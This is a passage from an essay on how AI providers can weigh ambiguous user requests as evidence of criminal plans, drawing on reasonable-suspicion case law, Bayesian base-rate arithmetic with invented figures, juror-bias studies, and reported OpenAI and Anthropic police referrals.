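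That is a reasonable answer for a stop on the pavement, since Sokolow was about to get into a taxi and the agents had no time to collect data. The Court gave a similar reason in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), which LibreTexts' *Reasonable Suspicion* reprints in edited form. Rehnquist wrote that judges have no empirical studies of what suspicious behaviour implies, so they must rely on common sense. An AI provider is better placed because it may hold the requests of millions of other users, and can count how many of them asked the same things. The Ninth Circuit's demand for data would therefore be a good rule for a provider, though it was a poor one for airport police.

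Justice Marshall's dissent in *Sokolow* also shows that a warning sign is not evidence if the opposite behaviour would count against the person too. He collected cases in which agents had found it suspicious that a passenger was first off the plane, last off, or in the middle. They had also cited one-way and round-trip tickets, travelling alone and with a companion, and acting nervously and too calmly. A reviewer would make the same mistake by treating blunt questions as a sign of criminal purpose and carefully worded ones as a sign of concealment.

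### Reading the facts together

Later cases concerned lower courts that had explained away each fact separately. *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), also in the LibreTexts chapter, involved a minivan on a remote dirt road in Arizona. The driver slowed sharply when he saw a border patrol agent, sat rigidly and did not look at him. The children in the back, their knees raised by something on the floor, waved on and off for several minutes as if instructed to. The van then turned at the last junction that would let it avoid a checkpoint. The appeals court had given no weight to facts with an easy innocent explanation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "divide-and-conquer analysis", noting that slowing down might be unremarkable on a busy San Francisco highway but quite unusual on that road.

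The U.S. Supreme Court's *District of Columbia v. Wesby* (2018) applied the same reasoning to arrests. Police found 21 people at a late-night party in a nearly bare house that neighbours said was vacant. The guests could not say who had invited them, and those who called it a bachelor party could not name the bachelor. A woman told officers by phone that she had given permission, then admitted she had no right to use the house. The police arrested everyone for unlawful entry. The charges were dropped, and sixteen guests sued and won $680,000 in damages. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas wrote that "the whole is often greater than the sum of its parts", and the Court held that the facts, taken together, gave the officers probable cause because they showed a "substantial chance" of a crime.

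The Court repeated that sentence in April 2026, in *District of Columbia v. R.W.* An officer answering a 2 a.m. call about a suspicious car saw two passengers jump out and run, and the driver begin to reverse with a rear door still open. A local appeals court had disregarded the call and the passengers' flight, then found that the late hour and a few feet of movement were not enough. The Supreme Court thought the passengers' flight was the most revealing fact and should have been considered.

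Justice Jackson dissented, writing that any readable opinion has to go through the facts in turn and say how much weight each one gets, and that the majority had done the same. She also thought the lower court had good reason to give the call no weight, because a colleague's unsupported hunch cannot give an officer reasonable suspicion.

A reviewer can follow both the majority and Jackson by giving each request a weight, writing it down, and asking how the other evidence changes it. Her point about the call matters even more at a provider, where reviewers often open a file because of a monitor's high score. If the monitor calculated that score from the five museum questions, a reviewer who treats the score as a sixth piece of evidence counts the questions twice.

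These rulings allow police to stop people briefly, pat them down for weapons or arrest them, but none lowers the standard for a conviction. Gilberto Valle's chats, searches and trip to Maryland formed a much fuller pattern than Sokolow's tickets, and he was still acquitted. The cases also make suspicion look more accurate than it is, because travellers whom the police stop, search and release rarely go to court. Most of the published opinions therefore involve stops that turned up cocaine, marijuana or a gun.

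### Calculating the chance of a plan

*Wesby* repeats an older statement that probable cause is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Reviewers need not put a percentage in their files either, since any exact figure would be falsely precise. But an example calculation, in which every number is invented, is useful because it exposes two errors that are hard to notice in words.

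The calculation starts with the base rate, which is how common planned misuse is among all users before the reviewer considers any evidence. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is planning a burglary. Each piece of evidence then has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable it is if the user plans harm than if not. If 10% of burglars and 2% of everyone else would ask a particular question, its ratio is 5. The rule for combining them, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

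odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds at the start are 1 to 99,999. The table multiplies them by a ratio for each museum question in turn.

| Question | Invented likelihood ratio | Chance of a planned burglary so far |
|---|---|---|
| The museum's likely closing routine | 5 | 0.005% |
| How long such places keep camera footage | 8 | 0.04% |
| Hiring a van without a credit card | 3 | 0.12% |
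| What silver dealers ask about ownership | 10 | 1.2% |
| How fast private guards respond to an alarm | 4 | 4.6% |

The five ratios multiply to 4,800, which is strong evidence, but the chance of a burglary is still below one in twenty. People tend to overlook the base rate when a story fits as well as this one does, so a reviewer may forget how few users are burglars.

Even 4.6% is too high, because the multiplication assumes that the questions are independent. This means that among users planning a burglary, and among innocent users, asking one question doesn't change the chance of asking another. That is plainly untrue of innocent users. A novelist writing a burglary needs all five answers, so one who asks about camera footage for chapter three is much more likely than a random user to ask about guards for chapter four. The same is true of the security consultant. After the first two or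 three questions, the rest add little evidence, because the innocent people who asked those would often ask the rest as well.

Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million users are planning a burglary, and one in 50 of those planners, or two people, would ask all five questions. If the questions were independent, about 42 innocent users would also ask all five, and planners would make up about 4.6% of the group. But suppose the provider checks and finds about 1,000 innocent users who asked all five, most of them writers, consultants and students. Planners are then only about 0.2% of the group, and the joint likelihood ratio for the five questions falls from 4,800 to 200.

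So the Court's sentence about the whole and its parts needs a qualification. The whole is greater than its parts when innocent people rarely do the things together, as with a driver who reverses away with a door open just after his passengers have fled. But if one innocent purpose explains everything, the combined evidence is weaker than the separate pieces suggest. A reviewer can often tell the two cases apart by looking for a single ordinary project that would need all the answers, and at least two such projects fit the museum questions.

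### Adding the stated plan

In version B the user also writes that he will take the silver on the 14th to pay a debt. Suppose that one burglar in ten would write such a sentence, compared with one innocent user in 10,000. The ratio is 1,000. The five questions, with their joint ratio of 200, put the chance of a burglary at 0.2%, and the added sentence raises it to about 67%. That sentence is stronger evidence than all five questions together, which is a practical reason to look for independent evidence of purpose. Using the mistaken figure of 4,800, which ignores the dependence between the questions, would give about 98% and make a conclusion with one chance in three of being wrong look nearly certain.

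But the ratio of 1,000 needs the same scrutiny, because it compares burglars with innocent users in general, and the reviewer is looking at someone who has already asked the five questions. If he is innocent, he may well be a novelist, and novelists write sentences like that. If one in 200 of the innocent people who ask all five questions would also write that sentence, the ratio falls to 20.

| Evidence | Questions treated as independent (4,800) | Questions taken jointly (200) |
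|---|---|---|
| The five questions only | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| With the statement, ratio 20 | 49% | 3.8% |
| With the statement, ratio 1,000 | 98% | 67% |

The difference between 3.8% and 67% comes entirely from how often innocent people in this user's position write such things. A chapter outline in the surrounding messages would lower the ratio, perhaps below 1 if burglars hardly ever write one, and a real overdraft would raise it. Ten more questions about alarms would change it much less, since the novelist would ask those too.

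The base rate matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is. With the more favourable figures (a joint ratio of 200 and a ratio of 1,000 for the statement), the chance of a burglary would be about 95% if the base rate were one in 10,000, but about 17% if it were one in a million. The base rate also varies with the kind of misuse, since shoplifters are far more common than people planning to release a virus. A reviewer who moves from fraud cases to mass-casualty threats should expect a much larger share of the alarming files to be innocent.

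This is a reason to be modest about the numbers, but the direction of each correction is clear. Rare crimes need stronger evidence, and questions with a shared innocent purpose count for less than they seem to. A provider can also sometimes find an upper limit on the likelihood ratio without guessing, because the ratio is highest when every planner asks the questions. If one innocent user in 10,000 asks all five, the joint ratio can't exceed 10,000. Even if all 100 planners asked them, they would be 100 of the 1,100 people who did, or about 9%. The provider could calculate that figure from a count of its own users and an estimate of the base rate, without knowing how burglars use chatbots.

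### What happens across millions of users

The same arithmetic applies to monitors, with more people affected. In the earlier example of 10 million users and 100 planners, suppose the provider's monitor catches 85% of the planners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would do better than any setting in the tests of grouping requests across accounts, although those tests counted conversations, not users.

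The monitor flags 85 people who are planning misuse and about 100,000 who are not, so only about one flag in 1,200 is right. For half the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 118,000 harmless users.

The monitor still leaves the provider with far fewer people to look at, and it misses only 15 planners. A random user has a one in 100,000 chance of being a planner, compared with about one in 1,200 for a flagged user. But a reviewer can conclude almost nothing about a particular person from a flag alone. If each file takes ten minutes to review, the false flags would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year.

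A second check helps, but less than people expect. Suppose the reviewers recognise 90% of the real planners and wrongly confirm only 1% of the innocent people. They would confirm about 77 planners and 1,000 innocent users, so roughly 93% of the people they confirmed would still be innocent. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. If both react to the same alarming words, the innocent novelists whom the monitor wrongly flagged are also the people the reviewers are most likely to misjudge. A second reading is most valuable when it uses information the first lacked, such as the earlier conversation or a reply from the user.

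### What is known about real preparation

Invented ratios can show how the reasoning works, but a provider would want real ones. Researchers have studied what attackers did beforehand, mostly in cases of mass shootings and terrorism. Their findings help estimate how often attackers behave in a given way, but a likelihood ratio also requires an estimate of how often people who aren't planning an attack do the same.

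In *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States Between 2000 and 2013*, the FBI researchers Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) examined 63 attackers. Where the timing was known, 77% had spent a week or more planning, and 46% had spent a week or more preparing, for example by getting weapons. On average, the attackers had shown four or five kinds of behaviour that worried people around them, and 56% had revealed to a third party an intention to harm someone, which threat assessors call leakage.

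Leakage resembles the stated intention in version B, so it is encouraging that it was common. But the study had no comparison group of people who attacked nobody, so the 56% gives only the top half of the ratio. The ratio is 560 if one harmless person in 1,000 says something similar, but about 11 if one in 20 does because people joke, boast and lose their temper. The study doesn't show which ratio is closer to the truth, and the same problem applies to the worrying behaviours. It also leaves out people who planned a shooting and gave up, whom a provider would encounter too.

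The data in *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017), by Gill, Corner and colleagues, are closer to what a provider sees. They studied 223 convicted terrorists in the UK and found that 61% had been active online in connection with radicalisation or attack planning, and 54% had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they intended to do. Those who acted within a cell were more likely to have learned online than those who did not, so online research was not just a substitute for having accomplices.

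That last comparison is between different terrorists. It could help an investigator who already has a suspect, but it does not show how a terrorist's searches differ from those of a chemistry student, a journalist or a frightened parent. The sample may also overstate how much planners do online, because some UK terrorism offences consist of collecting information, and anyone convicted of one will have done that. All of these cases also came before people could ask a chatbot, and people give chatbots longer and more personal explanations than they type into a search box.

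So neither study can give a likelihood ratio for a question about guards, the five museum questions together, or even a statement of intent. The studies are also about shootings and terrorism, which may have little in common with theft.

Some newer research has started to collect the missing data on the general public. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the public to estimate how common the supposed risk factors for violent extremism are. That is the right comparison, and it guards against treating a common misfortune as a warning sign. But the study measures people's circumstances, attitudes and behaviour, not the requests they send to an AI model.

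A provider could do part of this itself. Planners are so rare that nearly everyone in a random sample of users is harmless, so the provider could get a good estimate of the bottom half of the ratio without learning what those users did next. It would count how often they ask the museum questions, separately and together, comparing security firms' accounts only with each other, and likewise for fiction-writing apps. The top half is harder to estimate because it requires a reasonable number of confirmed planners, and those the provider has caught may differ from those it has missed. Until both figures are available, reviewers should be suspicious of any claim that a pattern is "typical of attackers" unless it comes with a figure for everyone else.

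### How people judge ambiguous preparation

Reviewers must make these judgements without reliable ratios, so it matters how people make them. The best evidence comes from research on jurors. *Attempted Justice* (Sood, 2019) begins with Charles Rizzo, who in 1927 drove around the Bronx with three other men, armed and in a stolen car, looking for a man carrying a company's payroll. They never found him. A jury convicted Rizzo of attempted robbery, but New York's highest court reversed the conviction because he had not come dangerously near to committing the robbery. Lawyers generally regard this older "proximity" test as more lenient towards defendants than the Model Penal Code's "substantial step" test, under which Rizzo would probably have lost.

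Sood tested this in three experiments with people who had no legal training. In the first, she gave them innocent, ambiguous or guilty facts and one of the two legal tests. In the second, she varied the crime (terrorism, arson or trespass) and used real jury instructions. In the third, which she calls "Michael vs. Mohamed", she varied the defendant's implied religion (Muslim, Christian or, in a control version, neither).

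Contrary to what law schools teach, the proximity test favoured the prosecution more than the substantial step test did among these participants. It also seemed more open to bias from the type of crime and the defendant's implied religion, and this bias could lead to either harshness or leniency. Sood suggests that asking people how near someone came to a crime makes them think of nearness, and so of danger, and that this sense of threat then activates stereotypes. This explanation is more speculative than the results.

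Robinson and Darley's earlier study, *Objectivist Versus Subjectivist Views of Criminality*, helps explain why intention has such influence. They asked whether ordinary people share the modern codes' emphasis on what an offender meant to do. People largely did when deciding whether someone had committed a crime, but gave more weight to what he had actually done when deciding how much to punish him. If intention settles the first question, anything that affects how people see the intention can change the answer, even a name that adds no evidence.

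Unlike these participants, reviewers have training, see many cases and read text instead of facing a defendant, so the effects might not be the same size. But like the participants, reviewers apply vague standards to ambiguous conduct, and they may see a user's name, language, location or mention of prayer. If Michael and Mohamed asked the same museum questions, the likelihood ratio would be the same for both unless the provider had real evidence otherwise.

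Sood's results suggest that the wording of a reviewer's instructions deserves testing. "How close is this user to committing a crime?" invites the reviewer to assume that there is a crime to be close to. It would be safer to ask first what evidence there is of a plan, apart from the requests, and which innocent purpose would best explain them. The form could hide the user's name and location until the reviewer has answered, since these seldom matter to the first judgement. (Language is harder to hide, and an idiom may be exactly what the reviewer needs to understand a threat.)

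A provider can also check its own reviewers as Sood checked her participants. It can write pairs of files that differ only in a name or a religious reference, mix them into the ordinary work, and compare the decisions. To get a false-positive rate for its reviewers as well as its software, it can add sequences from real novelists and consultants who have agreed to take part, and count how often reviewers find a plan where there was none.

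### Training a monitor on reviewers' decisions

Many monitors are models, and a provider may train them on reviewers' past decisions. A monitor trained this way learns to predict what a reviewer would decide, not whether the user was planning a crime. If reviewers mark every five-question sequence about museums as a burglary plan, the monitor will give a high risk score to a novelist who asks similar questions. If reviewers are harsher on Muslim users, the monitor can repeat that bias across millions of people, most of whose conversations no reviewer will read. Deleting names from the training data may not be enough, since a dialect or a reference to a festival can also suggest that a user is Muslim.

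Accuracy figures can hide the problem. If the provider tests the monitor against more labels from the same reviewers, the monitor's answers will be counted as correct when they repeat the reviewers' mistakes. The labels also come mostly from files that an earlier monitor flagged, so they leave out planners the old system missed and the many harmless users who never triggered a flag. The provider needs some randomly chosen conversations in the training and test data to see either group.

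A monitor's scores can mislead even when its training examples are labeled correctly, if harmful examples are much more common in training than in real use. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because a set with one planner in 100,000 would have too few harmful examples to learn from. Suppose a monitor trained on a balanced set gives a conversation a score of 0.9, and 90% of the conversations with that score in the set are harmful. The odds of harm are then 9 to 1, and because the set is evenly split, the likelihood ratio is also 9. Among real users, with a base rate of one in 100,000, a ratio of 9 means about a 0.009% chance that the user is planning misuse. A reviewer who reads the score as a 90% chance overestimates it by a factor of about 10,000.

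The labels should record more than "misuse" or "not misuse". For version A, reviewers could note that there is no independent evidence of purpose and that fiction or security work would explain the requests equally well. For version B, they should identify the sentence about the silver and note whether the surrounding messages read like a story. A model trained on those separate judgements is more likely to learn that this sentence, not the number of questions about cameras and vans, distinguishes the two versions. Reviewers also need the option to answer "cannot tell". If the form forces them to choose, the monitor will receive a guess presented as a finding.

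## Choosing a response and hearing the user

A criminal jury can only convict or acquit, but an AI provider has milder options, such as leaving a detail out of an answer or asking what the answer is for. Neither step accuses anyone of a crime. The provider can also make a report that sends the police to someone's home. The evidence it needs depends on which step it is considering.

### The ladder of responses

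| Response | Evidence needed | Cost to an innocent user | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | None | None | No, the user keeps the answer |
| Answer with less detail | An earlier warning sign, or a subject that is risky whoever asks | A vaguer answer | Yes |
| Ask about purpose | Requests that fit both a crime and an ordinary project | A little time and privacy | Mostly |
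| Refuse | Some sign of a harmful purpose, or information too dangerous to give anyone | Lost help | Yes |
| Restrict the account | Independent evidence of purpose, or repeated attempts to get dangerous help | Interrupted work | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Ban | Good independent evidence of purpose, checked by a person | Loss of the service and perhaps of saved work | Partly |
| Refer to the police | Strong independent evidence of purpose, and serious harm in prospect | A police visit, an arrest or worse | No |

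A simple calculation explains why the evidence has to get stronger further down the table. Let *p* be the chance that the user is planning a crime, *B* the harm that a step would prevent if he is, and *C* the harm it would do if he isn't. On average the step does more good than harm when *p* × *B* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If a needless police visit does as much harm as a burglary, and a justified visit always prevents the burglary, then *B* equals *C*. The provider should then call the police only if a burglary is more likely than not.

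Now suppose that withholding the museum's likely closing routine does a novelist one-thousandth as much harm as a burglary causes. *B* includes only the harm that withholding the answer prevents, and a burglar who gets no answer can still learn the routine by watching from across the road at closing time. If withholding the answer would stop one burglary in 50, the threshold is about 5%, compared with about 0.1% if it would stop every burglary.

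So refusing to give ordinary information is harder to justify than the small downside of refusing suggests. Instructions for making a nerve agent are different, because a refusal might seriously hinder the user and the harm would be enormous.

Asking about purpose can produce new evidence, including evidence in the user's favour. A bare claim to be writing a novel changes little, since a burglar can make it too. If 60% of innocent users and 50% of burglars would make that claim, the likelihood ratio is about 0.83, which barely lowers the chance of a plan. Details help more, because a novelist can usually describe the chapter, while a burglar has to invent one and avoid contradicting it. Asking is also useful without any suspicion, because a security consultant needs a different answer from a novelist.

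In version A, where the reviewer has only the five museum questions, the model should answer them. It may ask what they are for if that would improve the answers. With the invented figures used earlier, the chance of a burglary was about 0.2%, well below the 5% needed to justify even a refusal. The model will probably have answered all five questions by the time a reviewer opens the file, and the reviewer should close the file without restricting the account.

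Version B adds the sentence about taking the silver on the 14th to pay a debt. If the surrounding messages include a chapter outline, the reviewer should treat version B like version A. If they describe the user's real overdraft and quarrels with creditors, the reviewer should stop the model from helping with the museum, suspend the account and ask him about the sentence. He might reply that his family lent the silver to the museum, and a copy of the loan agreement would probably settle the matter. If he has no plausible explanation, a ban would be reasonable.

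Asking the user also reveals that somebody has noticed. That may be enough to stop a burglary, but it would be a poor way to handle someone who seems about to shoot people, because he might act sooner or move to another service.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether the account had broken the company's rules and whether to report it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it.

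O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that from what the company could see at the time, it had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

Van Rootselaar got round the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it missed this one.

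On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, carried out a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to police, she killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life. OpenAI discovered her second account after her name became public, and gave it to the police.

Canadian ministers summoned the company to a meeting, and O'Leary sent her letter two days later, on 26 February. She promised clearer lines of communication with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and further work on the referral rules. She also wrote that OpenAI had already loosened those rules and that if it discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer it.

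British Columbia announced in September that it had sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco. Weichel (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* that the province alleges OpenAI's review team recommended notifying the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the company's leaders refused. The province claims that one call "could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied briefly, expressing sympathy and a commitment to safety work. A week earlier, it had asked the court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims and their families, arguing that the cases should be heard in British Columbia.

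OpenAI has admitted that it considered a referral and decided against it, but not that managers overruled the reviewers. If managers did overrule them, the reviewers had recognised the danger under the old rules, and looser rules might have made little difference. Otherwise, the rules are a more likely explanation for the decision not to refer.

The public cannot tell which, because nobody has published the conversations. The province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give them to her government. Even the full conversations would not show how many other banned users had written similar things without hurting anyone.

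The case shows a weakness of banning someone without doing anything else. A dangerous user learns from the ban that the provider is watching, and the provider loses the conversations in which it might have seen the plan develop. If a reviewer bans someone over possible violence without referring them, the reviewer should record why, and the provider should look especially carefully for a new account.

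### OpenAI's test for calling the police

OpenAI's rule in 2025 was fairly narrow. Gizmodo reported that human reviewers could contact the police if they judged someone an imminent threat to others. By the time of O'Leary's letter, the company had brought in mental health, behavioural and police experts and made the criteria "more flexible", so a user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack to meet them.

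OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives the test as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Reviewers read flagged messages alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. A small share of cases gets a deeper investigation using "structured criteria", which the post does not list.

The flexibility about target, means and timing is sensible because Gilberto Valle's fantasies were full of those details, and someone who intends a massacre may never type a date.

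The change of wording from "planning" to "risk" deserves more scrutiny because a risk is someone else's estimate of what a person might do. A lonely, angry user who keeps asking about past shootings might seem riskier than average without having planned anything. If reviewers can refer him on that basis, they no longer need independent evidence of purpose. OpenAI may still require such evidence in practice, but its published test doesn't.

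On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. If ChatGPT has the 900 million weekly users that Malkin reported, that is about one referral for every 4.5 million users. Referrals are therefore very rare, but the figure doesn't show how many were justified. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier total for comparison and no breakdown by country, type of threat or result.

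OpenAI said the referrals were disrupting violent plots and cited two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazilian authorities. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. He may have been very dangerous, but his lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not see whether the model had suggested an idea or whether he and the model were acting out a story.

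The same announcement introduced milder responses. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused when recent chats contain warning signs of violence. This resembles the company's safety summaries. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically if a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if that happens repeatedly. A crime novelist could trigger both responses, and OpenAI gave no figures on how often its systems mistake harmless users for dangerous ones.

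OpenAI is limiting the practical information it gives teenagers about weapons and security systems, even without any sign of violent intent. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) adds that the limit applies even when a question appears harmless. A 16-year-old writing about a museum heist might therefore get a vague answer about cameras and guards. That is a real loss, but the student isn't accused of anything and can still write the story. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) explains that adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through an outside company.

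### Anthropic's reports to the police

Reporters have described several cases in which Anthropic told the authorities about a Claude user. In the first, a man in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which draws on a report in *The San Francisco Standard*, dates the messages to a Friday in August 2026. Anthropic banned the account and called the police the following Tuesday. The man told the newspaper he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him when it published its report in early September.

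Boguslaw, an investigative reporter critical of the company's security work, writes that Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing its own policy. According to Common Dreams, the company told officers that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", a much broader threat than targeting one executive. He may have written other things that justified that description, but the police had no way to check. The refusal kept his words private but exposed him to a police investigation, which seems like the wrong compromise. A provider worried enough to call the police should give them the relevant messages, the model's replies and any context that points to innocence, and leave out the rest of the account.

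Anthropic was also reporting a threat against itself. A company can't ignore threats to its own staff, but it may believe them more readily than other threats, so someone outside its security team should review the decision.

The second case began on 26 September, when a 30-year-old Florida woman allegedly told Claude that she was going to shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, a human team reviewed them and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. She said she used AI like a "diary". *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) gives the maximum penalty for the charge as 15 years in prison.

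The Florida messages are much stronger evidence than the museum questions because they contain a stated intention, a target and a claim to have the means. She is charged with making a written threat, so prosecutors don't have to prove that she planned an attack. But the statute requires that she sent the threat in a way that let another person view it, and her lawyer may argue that a private chat with a machine doesn't qualify.

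In a third case, a man in South Korea got angry with Claude's answers on 24 November and wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives as freight. 김 (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, reports that Anthropic alerted the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. Officers went to his flat on 2 December, with a special operations unit on standby. That was eight days after the threat, a long delay if he had been serious. The officers reportedly found no explosives, accepted that he had been venting and closed the matter on the spot.

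These cases can't show how often Anthropic is right, because they include only those that reporters heard about. The company's privacy policy is also broad, allowing disclosure that it believes in good faith is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. Its report on government requests defines emergencies more narrowly, as danger of death or serious physical injury. The technology site Tom's Hardware, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), found that this report listed no emergency requests from police in late 2025 and left out referrals that Anthropic made on its own initiative.

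Google's public guidance covers its services generally. The company may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes it can prevent a death or serious physical harm, such as in cases of bomb threats or school shootings. Its published figures on user data count requests from governments, so they don't show how often the company contacts the police without being asked.

### What the law permits and requires

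The main US law on voluntary disclosure is section 2702 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from giving the contents to others. An exception permits, but doesn't require, a company to disclose the contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. Congress wrote the Act with email and data storage in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers chatbot conversations.

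If the Act does apply, the emergency exception would not let the provider send the user's messages to the police in version B, however strongly they suggested he planned the theft, because stealing silver from an empty museum endangers nobody's life. The provider might argue that he consented by accepting its privacy policy, but a court could reject that. The provider could still ban him, keep the records as its policies allow and hand them over if the police came with a warrant. The exception would allow disclosure if he wrote that he would take a knife in case a guard appeared.

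US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026.

A 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it defines these incidents mainly as dangerous failures of the model or its security, so a user's murder plan would not normally count. Two bills in Congress would have imposed wider duties, but neither became law. A 2015 bill would have made internet companies report terrorist activity they knew about, and the See Something, Say Something Online Act, first introduced in 2020, would have covered suspicious posts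 and messages about major crimes.

Canada's federal privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Internet services there must report child sexual abuse material. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for negligence and argues that the company should have warned the police, although the province cites no statute that required a warning.

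The closest American precedent may be *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. An AI provider knows much less about its users than a therapist knows about a patient, so it would be odd to hold it to a stricter duty.

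### Whether to report more people

The calculation at the start of the section gives the simplest argument for a lower threshold. Suppose a massacre is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless police visit. If a visit would always prevent the massacre, the provider should call the police whenever the chance of one exceeds about 0.1%. If a visit would prevent only one massacre in five, the threshold is still only about 0.5%.

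The police may also know things that the provider doesn't. A message that gives a reviewer a 1% suspicion could look very different to an officer who knows that the user has just bought a rifle and that a former partner has reported him for threats. Neither can connect those facts if the provider stays silent. This is a better argument than hindsight about Tumbler Ridge, because it explains how a weak referral could lead to stronger evidence.

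But at a threshold of 0.1%, the police could visit about 1,000 innocent people for each attacker. A hundredfold increase in OpenAI's referrals would mean roughly 220 a day, and officers would soon stop treating them as urgent. Some of the people they visited would be in a mental health crisis, which an armed officer at the door can make much worse. Others live in countries where the police might be more interested in their politics than in the supposed threat.

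A lower threshold for referral also harms users who never have contact with the police. People tell chatbots about rage and violent fantasies partly because they are ashamed to tell anyone else. If they expect to be referred, many will stop, and the model won't be able to calm them or suggest help. The harm is hard to measure, but those who stop could include some of the people the lower threshold is meant to catch.

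Civil liberties lawyers would add that a referral can avoid the safeguards that normally apply to the police. In the US, officers usually need a warrant to search someone's private messages, but the Fourth Amendment does not restrict a company that reads its own records and voluntarily gives them to the police. If the government required providers to search for suspicious conversations, courts might treat the providers as government agents and require warrants. Police who ask for data without a warrant in an emergency already face some scrutiny. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. Nobody outside the company makes a similar check when the company itself decides to contact the police.

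The best compromise is to relax the requirement that harm be imminent but still require evidence of purpose. If a user has seriously said that he will kill his classmates, the provider shouldn't wait for him to name a day. If he has only asked about past attacks, school timetables and body armour, more questions of the same kind shouldn't be enough, because a worried parent or a journalist might ask them too. The provider can instead send his file for expert review, and have the model answer more cautiously and ask him what is going on. If there is real evidence of danger but the police seem the wrong people to send, a crisis team or a contact the user has chosen may be better.

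### When the user gives up the plan

Suppose the user in version B writes on the 12th that he has decided not to take the silver and will talk to his bank instead. Under section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code, someone who has gone far enough for an attempt has a defence if he abandons the crime in a way that shows a "complete and voluntary renunciation of his criminal purpose". He does not meet this test if he gives up because the police have arrived or the crime has turned out to be harder than expected, which is not voluntary, or if he only puts it off until a better time or switches to a similar victim, which is not complete. For conspiracy, the Code also requires him to thwart the plan's success.

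The provider should take this message seriously. The user has probably not attempted anything yet, and treating him as a burglar after he has changed his mind would remove one reason to change it. The reviewer should record the withdrawal beside the original statement so that the next person to open the file sees both.

But the Code's test only partly suits a reviewer, because it is meant for deciding who deserves punishment, and the reviewer mainly wants to prevent harm. A user who gives up because the guards respond too quickly deserves little credit, but the museum is still safer. A user who goes silent after a refusal may have abandoned the burglary, found another chatbot or gone on holiday, so silence should count as neither withdrawal nor concealment. If nothing else happens after the 14th, the old suspicion should count for less over time and eventually come off his record.

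A refusal or warning should leave the user room to back out. If the model declines to help take property from the museum but offers to help with the debt, the user has an alternative. A permanent ban gives him much less reason to reconsider, which is another argument for suspending an account first when nobody is in immediate danger.

### Notice, appeal and published figures

A user can't correct a mistake without knowing what the provider thinks he did. A novelist learns almost nothing from a notice that he has "violated our policy on violent activities." The notice should identify the conversation, quote the passage that prompted it and explain how to reply. Quoting the passage could teach planners which words to avoid, but the provider can quote it without revealing how its monitor found it.

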